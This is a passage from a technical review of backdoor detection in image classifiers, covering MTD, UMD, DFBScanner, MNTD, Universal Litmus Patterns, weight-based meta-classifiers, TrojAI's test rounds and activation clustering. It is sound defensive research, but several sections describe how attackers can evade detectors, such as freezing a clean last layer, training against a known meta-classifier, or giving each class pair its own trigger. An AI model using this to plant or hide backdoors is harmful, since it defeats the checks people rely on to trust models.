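The threshold uses the same formula as STS, but allows the trigger to fail on δ = 10% of the images instead of 1%. For ten classes, uncertainty about whether an image reaches the target contributes −0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Uncertainty about which class the failures land in adds at most 0.1·log₂ 9 = 0.32 bits, when they spread evenly over the other nine classes. The threshold is the sum of these entropies, 0.79 bits. It rises to 1.01 bits for 43 classes and 1.50 for 1,283.

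Any trigger that works on at least 90% of images has an entropy at or below the threshold, but some weaker triggers do too. For example, a trigger that sends 77% of images to one class and 23% to another has an entropy of 0.78 bits. The looser threshold would also flag the natural trigger from the earlier STS example, which has an entropy of 0.37 bits. MTD avoids such false alarms only if its search on single images doesn't find natural triggers.

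### Perfect verdicts on twelve networks

For each dataset, the researchers tested one clean network and two backdoored ones, with triggers of 4×4 and 8×8 pixels. The table shows F1 for classifying whole networks as clean or backdoored and for identifying the target classes. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the F1 of a detector that flags every class.

| Dataset | Networks: Neural Cleanse | Networks: STS | Networks: MTD | Classes: MTD, 4×4 / 8×8 | Classes: flagging all |
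|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 |
| YouTube Face | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.46 |

With two backdoored networks and one clean one, an F1 of 0.8 is possible only if the detector flags all three. Its precision is then 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2·(2/3)/(5/3) = 0.8. STS therefore found every backdoored network but wrongly flagged two of the four clean ones. Having many triggers doesn't prevent STS from detecting a network, because STS needs to find only one of them.

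The paper concludes from the false alarm on CIFAR-10 that large, complex networks can have a transferable trigger even when they are clean. This doesn't explain the false alarm on MNIST, where the network had only two convolutional layers. The later version also mentions that STS fails when it has few images, which may be a better explanation.

Neural Cleanse missed all eight backdoored networks and flagged all four clean ones. MTD classified all twelve networks correctly, but only four were clean, so its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 60%.

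### Flagging almost every traffic sign

The results for individual classes are much weaker on the traffic-sign and YouTube Face datasets. The paper attributes this to similarity between classes, since the shortcut to a targeted speed limit sign also leads to the other speed limits. The later version lists six clean traffic-sign classes that MTD wrongly flagged, four related to speed limits and two showing arrows.

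The full list of flagged classes in that version shows that MTD flagged 42 of the 43 classes in the network with 4×4 triggers, including all 13 clean ones. The only class it didn't flag was a target. Similarity between signs can't explain this, because the clean classes included the stop sign and the priority road sign, which hardly resemble any other sign.

MTD therefore gave no useful information about which traffic signs were targets. Its F1 of 0.81 is slightly below what a detector would get by flagging every class. The researchers tried values of δ from 1% to 20%, and none beat this baseline on the traffic signs or YouTube Face. On MNIST, the scores in the table match those for δ = 1% rather than the stated 10%. At 10%, the paper's other results show 0.82 for the 4×4 triggers, the same as flagging all ten digits.

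MTD may still be good at detecting that a network has a backdoor. It flagged no class in the clean traffic-sign network, so training with thirty movable triggers probably made the backdoored network unusually sensitive to small patches in general. But a defender would have to repair almost all classes or find the targets in another way.

### The region has to fit the trigger

MTD's F1 score on the CIFAR-10 network with 8×8 triggers fell from 1.0 to 0.0 when the search could change the whole image, presumably because the search found changes specific to each image. Restricting the search to a small region prevents this by leaving little room for such changes.

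The text describes the region as a quarter of the image, but the formula makes it a quarter of the image's width and height, or 8×8 pixels on CIFAR-10. This is the same size as the largest trigger tested on that dataset. The region's position didn't matter because the triggers worked anywhere in the image.

A trigger in a fixed place is harder to find. In a test on one such backdoor, MTD flagged only the true target, but the researchers had given it the trigger's location. When the location is unknown, they suggest trying nine regions across the image. Nine 8×8 regions cover at most 56% of a 32×32 image, so this approach needs the larger region described in the text. The later version instead describes searching the whole image with a penalty on the number of changed pixels, as Neural Cleanse does, and reports that this detected a CIFAR-10 network with 16×1-pixel triggers.

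An attacker could also train a trigger to work on only some images of a class. The later version argues that this is difficult, because a trigger trained on darkened stop signs still worked on 78% of brightened ones. But 78% isn't enough for MTD to detect the trigger. If the failures were spread evenly over the other 42 classes, the entropy would be 1.95 bits, nearly twice the threshold. A test set with both dark and bright images would give a lower entropy, so whether MTD detects the trigger depends on which images the defender has.

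### UMD: transfer between class pairs

Both methods work only when the trigger sends most images to one class. *UMD* also covers triggers whose target depends on the source class. It reverse-engineers a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, then measures how well each trigger works for other pairs.

The transferability from pair (s, t) to pair (s′, t′) is the share of images from class s′ that the model classifies as t′ when the trigger recovered for (s, t) is added. Suppose one planted trigger makes the model classify cats as deer and ships as trucks. The trigger recovered from the cats should then also make it classify ships as trucks. A natural trigger that makes the model classify cats as dogs might look like a dog's snout, which would not be expected to have this effect on ships. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, so UMD calculates 90·89 = 8,010 transferability values.

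The paper proves that a trigger recovered for one backdoored pair transfers to another backdoored pair at least as well as to a clean pair. The proof assumes an ideal case, in which the attack always works and the search recovers an optimal trigger. The result holds because the planted trigger does as well as possible on all the backdoored pairs at once. The theorem doesn't limit transfer between clean pairs, so it doesn't rule out false alarms.

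UMD next looks for a set of pairs whose triggers work on one another but not on pairs outside the set. For a candidate set A, it calculates

H(A) = (lowest average transferability between a pair in A and the rest of A) − (highest average transferability from A to a pair outside A)

The first average counts both directions. No two pairs in A may have the same source class, because a single trigger can send each class to only one target.

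Suppose a network has three backdoored pairs with a transferability of 0.9 between them, and all other values are 0.1. The set of all three scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Leaving one out reduces the score to 0, because the transferability from the set to the missing pair is also 0.9. Adding a clean pair to the three also reduces it to 0, because that pair's average is 0.1. Checking every possible set would take too long, so UMD starts with two pairs that transfer well and adds one at a time.

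This procedure selects a set even in a clean network, so UMD also checks whether the set's triggers are unusually small. It takes the reciprocal 1/z of each trigger's size z, which makes small triggers stand out as large values, and calculates

r = (median of 1/z in A − median of 1/z outside A) / (1.4826 · MAD outside A)

This is still an outlier test, but the suspected pairs no longer distort the reference values. Using the median within A also means that one small natural trigger can't cause an alarm by itself. The threshold rises with the number N of pairs outside A:

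θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. θ is 3.2 when 80 pairs are outside the set and 4.0 when 1,763 are, as in a traffic-sign network with 43 selected pairs.

### Results by target configuration

The table shows the share of backdoored networks that UMD flagged, with K-Arm's share in brackets. The middle rows give the number of backdoored pairs for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, in that order. In these rows, each source class has a different target.

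| Target configuration | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 90% (100%) | 95% (100%) | 90% (90%) |
| 2, 20 or 3 pairs | 90% (90%) | 80% (95%) | 75% (60%) |
| 5, 30 or 5 pairs | 95% (70%) | 90% (85%) | 80% (65%) |
| 8, 40 or 8 pairs | 85% (65%) | 90% (80%) | 80% (90%) |
| All-to-all | 95% (45%) | 100% (75%) | 100% (80%) |

UMD's detection rate doesn't fall as the number of targets grows. It clearly outperformed K-Arm on all-to-all networks, even though K-Arm had more favourable thresholds. K-Arm did at least as well on all-to-one backdoors. Most figures come from 20 networks, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little.

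The comparison with Neural Cleanse and PT-RED is less fair. UMD searched separately for each of the two kinds of trigger and raised an alarm if either search found a backdoor, while Neural Cleanse searched only for patches and PT-RED only for added signals.

UMD flagged 4 of 30 clean networks (13%) across the three datasets, although its threshold allows for a 5% false-positive rate. The difference could be due to chance, but running two searches also gives each clean network two opportunities to be wrongly flagged.

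An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that the grouping step reduces false positives. A simpler version selected pairs with unusually small triggers and kept those that also had high transferability with at least one other pair. It flagged 6 of 10 clean networks, while the full version flagged 1. With a much stricter threshold, set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simpler version still flagged 3.

UMD also reports which pairs are backdoored. In the networks it flagged, it found an average of 88% to 100% of these pairs on CIFAR-10 and 72% to 90% on the traffic signs. On Imagenette it found 96% for all-to-one attacks but only 65% for all-to-all attacks, a drop the paper attributes to natural backdoors. Even an incomplete list of pairs can be useful for repair. On CIFAR-10, retraining the flagged networks on the detected pairs cut the average attack success rate to at most 11.2%, though it lowered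 the clean accuracy of all-to-all networks from 93.7% to 91.9%.

### Where UMD has trouble

UMD detected 8 of 10 one-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10, even though it needs at least two source-target class pairs that share a trigger. The triggers also caused images from some other classes to be misclassified as the target, in some cases more than 80% of them, which created accidental pairs that UMD could group.

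An attacker can probably prevent this by adding stamped images of other classes with their correct labels, as TrojAI's testers did, but the paper doesn't test this. UMD also detected only 6 of 10 backdoors from a clean-label attack.

To detect several all-to-one triggers, UMD needs a small extension that lets it select up to five separate sets of pairs. On ten networks with three patch triggers each, it flagged all ten as backdoored and identified 28 of the 30 triggers. It also mistook two other sets for backdoors.

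UMD detected 9 of 10 networks backdoored with a blended-picture trigger in each of four target configurations. For blended-picture and warping triggers, it searched for a change to the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

ABS raised more false alarms when it had few clean images, but UMD works better with fewer than its default of ten when it searches for added signals, as long as it has more than one. This is because a trigger that has to work on many images of a clean class tends to contain features of the target class, so it also works on other source classes with the same target, which looks like a planted backdoor. The UMD paper suggests using fewer images if too many pairs show high transferability.

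UMD's search took about 0.3 hours per network on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on the traffic signs and 4.3 hours on Imagenette, using one graphics card. At the traffic-sign speed of 5 seconds per class pair, the 1.6 million pairs in YouTube Face would take about three months. UMD would then need to compute 2.7 trillion transferability values, so it is practical only for networks with few classes.

### Detectors that benefit from many targets

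Some newer work suggests that additional targets can make a backdoor easier to find. *DeBackdoor* argues this about an attack that generates many triggers for several classes, because a detector needs to find only one trigger. The argument holds only for detectors that judge classes separately.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* tested a detector on backdoors triggered by a kind of object instead of an added mark. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets, the detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 1.00 for four of the five kinds of input it used. With a single backdoor, the best result on ResNet-18 networks was 0.86. An older detector, SODA, scored 0.14 to 0.21 on the networks with ten targets.

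DFBScanner, the detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), examines only the model's last layer, without inverting triggers or using any images. In that layer, each class has a list of weights and a bias, a constant added to its score. To give a target class the highest score on images with the trigger, training has to raise the class's bias or adjust its weights to the trigger's features.

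DFBScanner summarises these numbers with up to 62 statistics and compares the pattern across classes with that of clean reference networks. If every class is a target, none may stand out, but the overall pattern can still differ from a clean network's. The detector found all 120 networks with all-to-all backdoors in a test with six architectures on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

On one small architecture, the detector found 10 of 10 all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 but only 8 of 32 all-to-one backdoors with various patches. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm show the opposite trend. In the paper's full benchmark, which contains only all-to-one backdoored networks and clean ones, the detector flagged 97% of the backdoored networks and 4% of the 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network.

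An attacker who controls training can evade DFBScanner by taking the last layer from a clean network and keeping it fixed while planting the backdoor. DFBScanner then found only 12% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 2.5% of the traffic-sign networks. Fixing the layer reduced the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3, which many attackers would probably accept. Yu and colleagues suggest also inspecting earlier layers but haven't tested this.

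### What each method assumes

Restricting the source classes seems to help an attacker evade detection more than adding target classes does. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* found that one-to-one and several-to-one backdoors were consistently harder to detect than all-to-one backdoors with similar shares of poisoned images, across the datasets and detectors it tested.

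Whether MTD detects a trigger depends strongly on how many source classes it works on. In a ten-class network, a trigger that works perfectly on eight of the nine other classes leaves 10% of the images in one class. This gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, below the threshold of 0.79, so MTD would flag it. If the trigger works on only seven, 20% of the images stay in two classes and the entropy is 0.92 bits, so MTD would miss it. An all-to-all trigger gives the highest possible entropy, 3.32 bits.

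| Method | Source classes | Trigger size | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | trigger must work on about 71% of images | smaller than the change most images need on their own | 20 clean images per class, or 1 to 3 if there are more than two classes |
| MTD | nearly all | must fit the search region, unless the search covers the whole image | 20 to 128 clean images for the search and others for the transfer test |
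| UMD | any, but at least two pairs must share a trigger | smaller than for most class pairs | 10 to 20 clean images per class |
| DFBScanner | tested on all-to-one and all-to-all | no limit | reference networks, but no images |

Of the three methods that use transferability, UMD assumes the least about source classes, but it could still miss an attack that gives every source–target pair its own trigger. If each trigger worked only on its own source class, a trigger recovered for one pair wouldn't transfer to any other, and UMD would have no set of pairs to find. Its tests with several triggers don't cover this case, because each of those triggers worked on every source class.

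## Detectors trained on collections of models, and the TrojAI tests

Trigger inversion relies on assumptions about what a trigger looks like, and transferability tests rely on assumptions about which classes it affects. A defender can instead train a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, on many clean and backdoored networks to tell them apart. It takes a whole network as input and outputs a score for how likely that network is to contain a backdoor. This approach still depends on assumptions about triggers and targets, because the defender has to choose which example networks to train on.

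### MNTD: thousands of small networks and ten images

The best-known detector of this kind is MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built from "shadow" models, cheap stand-ins for the network under test. For each dataset, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models on only 2% of the training data. Each backdoored model had its own trigger, which followed the formula

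x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·p + α·x)

The mask m contains only zeros and ones, p is the pattern and α is the trigger's transparency. A program drew the settings at random for each model:

- In 80% of cases the mask was a square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels at a random position, and otherwise it covered the whole image.
- Every pixel of the pattern had a random colour.
- Whole-image triggers had a transparency of 0.8 to 0.95. A quarter of the squares were opaque, and the rest had a transparency of 0.5 to 0.8.
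- The trigger sent images of every class to one random target class.
- Between 5% and 50% of the training images were poisoned.

MNTD then feeds each network ten images and records the score of every class for each image, which gives 100 numbers for a network with ten classes. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, converts these numbers into a single score. The ten images start as random noise, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the meta-classifier's weights to make the clean and backdoored shadow models as easy to separate as possible.

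Adjusting the images requires the weights of the shadow models, which the defender has. The network under test only needs to output its class scores for the ten finished images, so MNTD also works on a network that runs on someone else's server.

Preparing MNTD for MNIST took about 14 hours, but checking each network took less than 3 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed 57 seconds per network, so MNTD saves time overall only if the defender has more than about 860 networks to check. The defender also has to repeat the preparation for every new task, because the images and scores are tied to one set of classes.

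Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on networks trained on half of each dataset. For small square triggers, its AUC was nearly 1.00 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.92 and 0.54 for Neural Cleanse. A version trained only on clean shadow models scored 0.62 and 0.64, so including backdoored shadow models in the training matters a lot.

### Triggers and targets outside the collection

For robustness, it matters more whether MNTD can detect backdoors unlike those in its collection. The table shows its AUC on test networks that differed from the shadow models in various ways.

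| What was new in the test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple-shaped trigger | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Heart-shaped trigger | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Trigger in the corners | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Diagonal trigger | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All-to-all targets | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor added to a finished network | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor that appears only after the user fine-tunes the network | 0.99 | 0.93 |
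| Shadow models trained on a similar but different dataset (square triggers) | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The new shapes cover many more pixels than a 5×5 square, but they aren't completely different from the training triggers, because a fifth of the backdoored shadow models had triggers that covered the whole image. All the new shapes also fit the mask-and-pattern formula. The paper doesn't test MNTD on warps, colour filters or triggers that change from image to image.

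The all-to-all result is more impressive, because the collection contained only all-to-one backdoors. Neural Cleanse scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the same networks. MNTD can succeed here because it needs only some consistent difference between the outputs of clean and backdoored networks, even if the trigger doesn't push images towards one class.

Changing the architecture had a larger effect. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on dog-versus-cat classifiers with five architectures and tested it on a sixth. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on which architecture they left out. They used only 64 shadow models per architecture, so MNTD might do better with a larger collection. Each test used 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks, too few to tell which architectures are harder.

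### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues proposed a similar method in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), a few months before MNTD. They too optimised a few images together with a classifier that reads the network's scores. They penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the images smooth. During training, they also switched off random neurons in the example networks so that the images would depend less on the details of one architecture.

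Their collection was less varied than MNTD's. They drew 20 triggers by hand, all the same size within each dataset, and used ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. Every backdoor was one-to-one. On traffic signs and TinyImageNet, the test networks also had source–target pairs that didn't occur in training.

With ten optimised images, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two architectures on traffic signs, and 0.92 on TinyImageNet. Ten random-noise images gave 0.86 on MNIST but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the other datasets, so most of the performance comes from optimising the images.

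Changing the trigger's size noticeably reduced detection performance. On traffic signs, patterns optimised for 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and patterns optimised for 5×5 triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on networks with 7×7 triggers. When the sizes matched, the same number of patterns scored 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture. Both sizes are small, and an attacker could make larger changes than this.

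MNTD probably coped better with new triggers because the triggers in its collection varied in size, position, colour and opacity. The two papers used different datasets and targets, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it fits Kolouri and colleagues' explanation of their own method, that each optimised image becomes a mixture of many triggers. A backdoored network would then react to the image if the network's trigger resembles something in the mixture.

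An attacker who has the finished meta-classifier and its images can evade either method by training the network to get a low score. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked against MNTD, with hardly any loss of accuracy or attack success. To counter this, they give the meta-classifier new random weights that the attacker can't know, and optimise only the images. Against attackers who practised on random meta-classifiers of their own, this version had an AUC of 0.95 for square triggers on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 for blended ones.

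### A good ranking without a usable threshold

Qiu and colleagues reran MNTD with its published code and found that it couldn't classify one network in isolation, because the code set the threshold at the median score of the test networks, half of which were backdoored. A defender with one downloaded network has no such test set, so Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the shadow models instead.

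With this threshold, MNTD was right about 50% to 53% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The test networks scored much higher than the shadow models. One MNIST meta-classifier had a threshold of −4.7, while the median test network scored 15.7, so the meta-classifier flagged practically every network. AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

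Even MNTD's ranking of the test networks depended on how long they had trained. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 networks for eight passes through the data instead of four, MNTD's AUC for square triggers fell from 0.96 to 0.50. Training the clean networks with smaller batches or more data also lowered the AUC. In each case the clean networks had learned more, and their MNTD scores were higher.

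They suspect that MNTD mainly detects how well trained a network is. A trigger is easy to learn, so a backdoored network may look better trained than a clean one after the same number of passes through the training data. This is plausible, but training only the clean networks for longer also creates a difference between the two groups that is unrelated to backdoors.

In a fairer test with 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks, each trained for 50 passes, the AUC was 0.43, which is consistent with chance for so few networks. However, these networks also had a different architecture (VGG11) from the shadow models, so either change could have caused the failure. When the clean networks were trained for 100 passes instead, the AUC dropped to 0.13, meaning that MNTD usually scored clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't explain this further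 drop.

A natural remedy would be to vary how long the models in the collection are trained, as well as their triggers, but neither paper tries this. It would also make the collection take longer to build. Qiu and colleagues point out that training thousands of shadow models already takes longer than training one good ResNet50, so the user might as well train their own classifier. But that requires enough data, and MNTD is meant for defenders who don't have it.

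### Classifying the weights directly

Other meta-classifiers examine a network's weights instead of its outputs. Reese and colleagues describe several that teams developed for TrojAI. A simple version calculates statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the layer can amplify its input. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor. This method requires no images, and once the classifier is trained, checking a network is usually fast.

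Another version works with individual weights:

1. It subtracts the weights of a reference network from those of the network under test and puts the differences on a common scale.
2. It tests how well each block of weights separates the clean example networks from the backdoored ones, and keeps the 25 best blocks.
3. From these it selects the 1,000 most informative weights.
4. It fits a logistic regression, which adds up the selected weights with learned coefficients and converts the sum into a probability.

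This works well if all the networks started from the same pretrained model, because a given weight then plays much the same role in each. In networks trained from scratch, its role differs from one network to the next. The neurons in a hidden layer can swap places without changing the output, as long as their connections move with them, so the first neuron in one network may do the same job as the fiftieth in another.

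Sorting the weights in each block by size removes this dependence on order, but it also discards each weight's position. The table shows the effect on the AUC for networks trained from scratch.

| Dataset | Architecture | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

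On the three architectures in TrojAI's last image-classification detection round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.96–1.00 to 0.80–0.94. A defender therefore needs to know how a network was trained before deciding whether to use sorting.

The sorted version can also detect unfamiliar triggers. On networks that classify pictures of clothing, its AUC was as high as 0.99 when the training networks had one trigger and the test networks another. This test was limited to two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark.

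A third approach, from the University of California, San Diego, analyzes only the final layer, as DFBScanner does. In most architectures, the features that enter this layer can't be negative. The target class must get the highest score for images of every kind that carry the trigger, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. The method checks these sums for a single outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which is designed for small samples. It therefore suits all-to-one backdoors, but several target classes could mask one another, much as they do in Neural Cleanse.

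### How TrojAI built its image tests

TrojAI tested these approaches on a much larger scale than most papers do. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The US standards institute NIST ran the tests. In five rounds, teams had to detect backdoors in image classifiers, with the following numbers of networks.

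| Round | Date | Released to the teams | Hidden test set | Second hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 | February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 11 | September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

These 6,479 networks are about a third of all the models in the programme. In the early rounds, the testers created the training images by placing an object, such as a traffic sign, in front of a photograph of a scene, such as a street. Their triggers were colour filters and polygons, placed on the sign or in the background, and some depended on the source class, colour or place.

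The testers tried to make sure that detectors would find backdoors and not just badly trained networks. A network that often confuses two signs can look backdoored, and so can one with natural backdoors. The testers therefore aimed for high accuracy and as much resistance to small optimised patches as was reasonable, and they excluded networks that missed their accuracy criteria.

Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines without an internet connection. This prevented people from inspecting the test networks and solving the problem by hand. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, see its score and adjust the detector, gradually fitting it to the test set. The second hidden set was for measuring this overfitting.

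### Results in the image rounds

The table shows the results of three teams that used trigger inversion. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the cross-entropy. The Purdue team, which included researchers from the University of Massachusetts, had developed K-Arm and EX-RAY.

| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.30 | not listed | not listed |
| 2 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
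| 3 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| 11 | not listed | 0.86 / 0.48 | not listed |

Purdue's results in all four of its rounds met the programme's early pass mark, a cross-entropy of about 0.35, while SRI's did so only in the fourth. Indiana's second-round detector ranked networks better than chance, but its cross-entropy was nine times that of a detector that always outputs a probability of 0.5, so it must have given many wrong answers with extremely high confidence.

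Purdue's AUC hardly changed from round to round, although the programme intended the rounds to get harder. This is more likely because the team improved its detector than because the new triggers and targets made no difference. In the K-Arm paper's tests, the basic version of K-Arm did clearly worse in the second round than in the first. Small differences between rounds mean little, since an AUC of 0.91 on 100 to 288 networks has an uncertainty of about ±0.04 to ±0.06.

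The scores also combine results for polygon and filter triggers, and for triggers that work everywhere and those that work only under certain conditions, so they may hide large differences between configurations.

Weight analysis did best in the eleventh round, as the next table shows.

| Method | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, with a reference network subtracted | 0.99 | 0.10 |
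| Individual weights, without a reference network | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Best result from other methods | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Gradients of the weights on images with triggers | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Trigger inversion (SRI) | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.68 | 0.75 |

This round suited weight analysis because it had only three architectures, teams had 288 labelled examples, and models in the later rounds typically started from public pretrained networks. Reese and colleagues note that a shared starting point makes detection much easier, because analysts can directly examine the changes from the original network.

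The gradient and histogram methods came from the same team and used similar meta-classifiers. The gradients measure how the network's error on images with triggers would respond to small changes in the weights. Using the gradients raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90, which suggests that inversion and weight analysis can work well together.

### Which backdoors leave the smallest trace

The Indiana team also tried to explain in theory why some backdoors are harder to detect than others. It compares two distributions of images and labels, one for the normal task and one for the task that includes the backdoor. The distance d between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The closer they are, the harder it should be to tell a backdoored network from a clean one. Under certain conditions, the distance lies within these limits:

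(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P

P is the probability that the trigger would work on an ordinary image. β measures how much weight the backdoor task gives to images with the trigger. κ is large if such images are rare in normal data, Δ measures how much the trigger changes the labels, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

If images with the trigger practically never occur naturally, κ is so large that the two limits coincide, and Z is 1 + β·P. The distance is then

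d = β·P / (1 + β·P)

Suppose β is 0.1 and there are ten equally common classes. An all-to-one trigger works on nine of them, so P is 0.9 and d is 0.083. A one-to-one trigger works on only one, so P is 0.1 and d is 0.010, about an eighth of the all-to-one value. This fits evidence from other papers that backdoors with few source classes are the hardest to detect.

An all-to-all trigger works on every class, so its distance is 0.091, slightly more than that of an all-to-one trigger. By this measure, an all-to-all backdoor isn't hidden, which fits MNTD's success in detecting it.

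Under the theory, P is larger if slightly altered versions of the trigger still activate the backdoor, so the backdoor should be easier to detect. An attacker can therefore leave less of a trace by making the network respond only to the exact pattern, though this would make a physical trigger less reliable. A trigger that already appears in many ordinary images has a small κ, which reduces the lower limit and may make detection harder.

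These statements concern distributions rather than a particular detector, so they can't be used to predict its AUC. An attacker may also defeat a detector without reducing the distance. For example, the Indiana team's own attack, GRASP, changes how quickly the network's output varies around images with the trigger, which misdirects gradient-based searches.

### Why inversion came out ahead overall

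Reese and colleagues concluded that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Inversion achieved acceptable results in 17 rounds, more than half of the total. The eleventh round doesn't support their conclusion, however, so the evidence for it comes largely from other tasks.

The clearest comparison comes from two rounds on object detectors. In the first, which used two architectures and a single dataset, inversion and the analysis of individual weights both had an AUC of 0.96. In the second, which used three architectures and several datasets, inversion had an AUC of 0.93, but the same weight analysis fell to 0.52, and none of its variants did better than 0.56. A method based on weight statistics reached 0.75. The teams had only 121 example models for the second round, too few to cover so much variety.

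Inversion needs fewer example networks because it searches for a trigger in each network separately, but it still depends on them. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several possible triggers for each network and trains a classifier on their shape, colour and success rate. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of example networks. An inversion method tuned on example networks could also become less accurate when the networks change.

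Network size matters for weight analysis partly because a large network can store a backdoor in many tiny changes instead of a few big ones. A simple task makes this easier because it leaves much of the network's capacity unused. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as the networks grew. They caution that the networks also differed in architecture, and that backdoors may be easier to see in ResNets than in VGG networks of similar size.

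Large networks also make it easier for a detector to overfit. Suppose a defender has 100 example networks, half of them backdoored, and checks ten million weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the weights are independent, the best of them will still separate the two groups by chance with an AUC of about 0.8. A detector that relies on weights selected this way will do well on the examples and fail on new networks. Avoiding this requires more example networks, and each one takes more compute to train when the networks are large.

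Inversion also has trouble with some large image classifiers, as Neural Cleanse's failures on deep networks showed. The largest models in TrojAI were language models, and inversion's perfect scores in one of the language-model rounds came from only 12 test models. TrojAI therefore provides good evidence that inversion works better on varied networks, but weaker evidence that it works better on large image classifiers.

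### From TrojAI's networks to downloaded ones

TrojAI's hidden test networks came from the same production process as the examples the teams received. A good score therefore shows that a detector works on new networks produced the same way, but not how well it works on networks that someone else trained on other data and for a different length of time. Training length alone can matter a lot, since MNTD collapsed after four extra passes through the data.

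The testers had also selected the clean networks for accuracy and tried to make them resistant to small patches. Many networks that people download have had no such preparation and are probably more likely to have natural backdoors, so a threshold that produced few false alarms in TrojAI could produce many more on them.

The programme recognised that defenders rarely have a thousand labelled models, so later rounds released fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that need little tuning. But the first four image rounds each provided at least 1,000 models, and even the eleventh provided 288. The results from these rounds therefore apply to a defender with far more reference models than the buyer of a single classifier is likely to have.

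## Detecting poisoned images instead of backdoored models

Someone who trains a network on images from the web can search the training set for poisoned images instead of reconstructing a trigger, but these are hard to find among thousands of clean images with the same label. Someone who only runs a finished network can check each image as it arrives.

### Two groups in one class

Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on pictures of the digit 6 and labels them 7. The network learns to output 7 for these images because of the trigger, and for real sevens because of their shape. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's last hidden layer:

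1. They train a network on the untrusted images.
2. They record the last hidden layer's activations for each image and sort the images by class.
3. Within each class, they reduce the activations to ten numbers per image and split the images into two clusters.
4. They decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the algorithm also splits clean classes into two clusters. A quick test is the silhouette score, which is high if the clusters are clearly separate. In nine image classes, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 with poisoned images and from 0.08 to 0.11 without them. The ranges overlap slightly, and a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poisoned images.

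Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower test, in which they retrained the network without the suspicious cluster and then used it to classify the images in that cluster. The retrained network assigned most clean images to their labelled class and most poisoned images to their true class.

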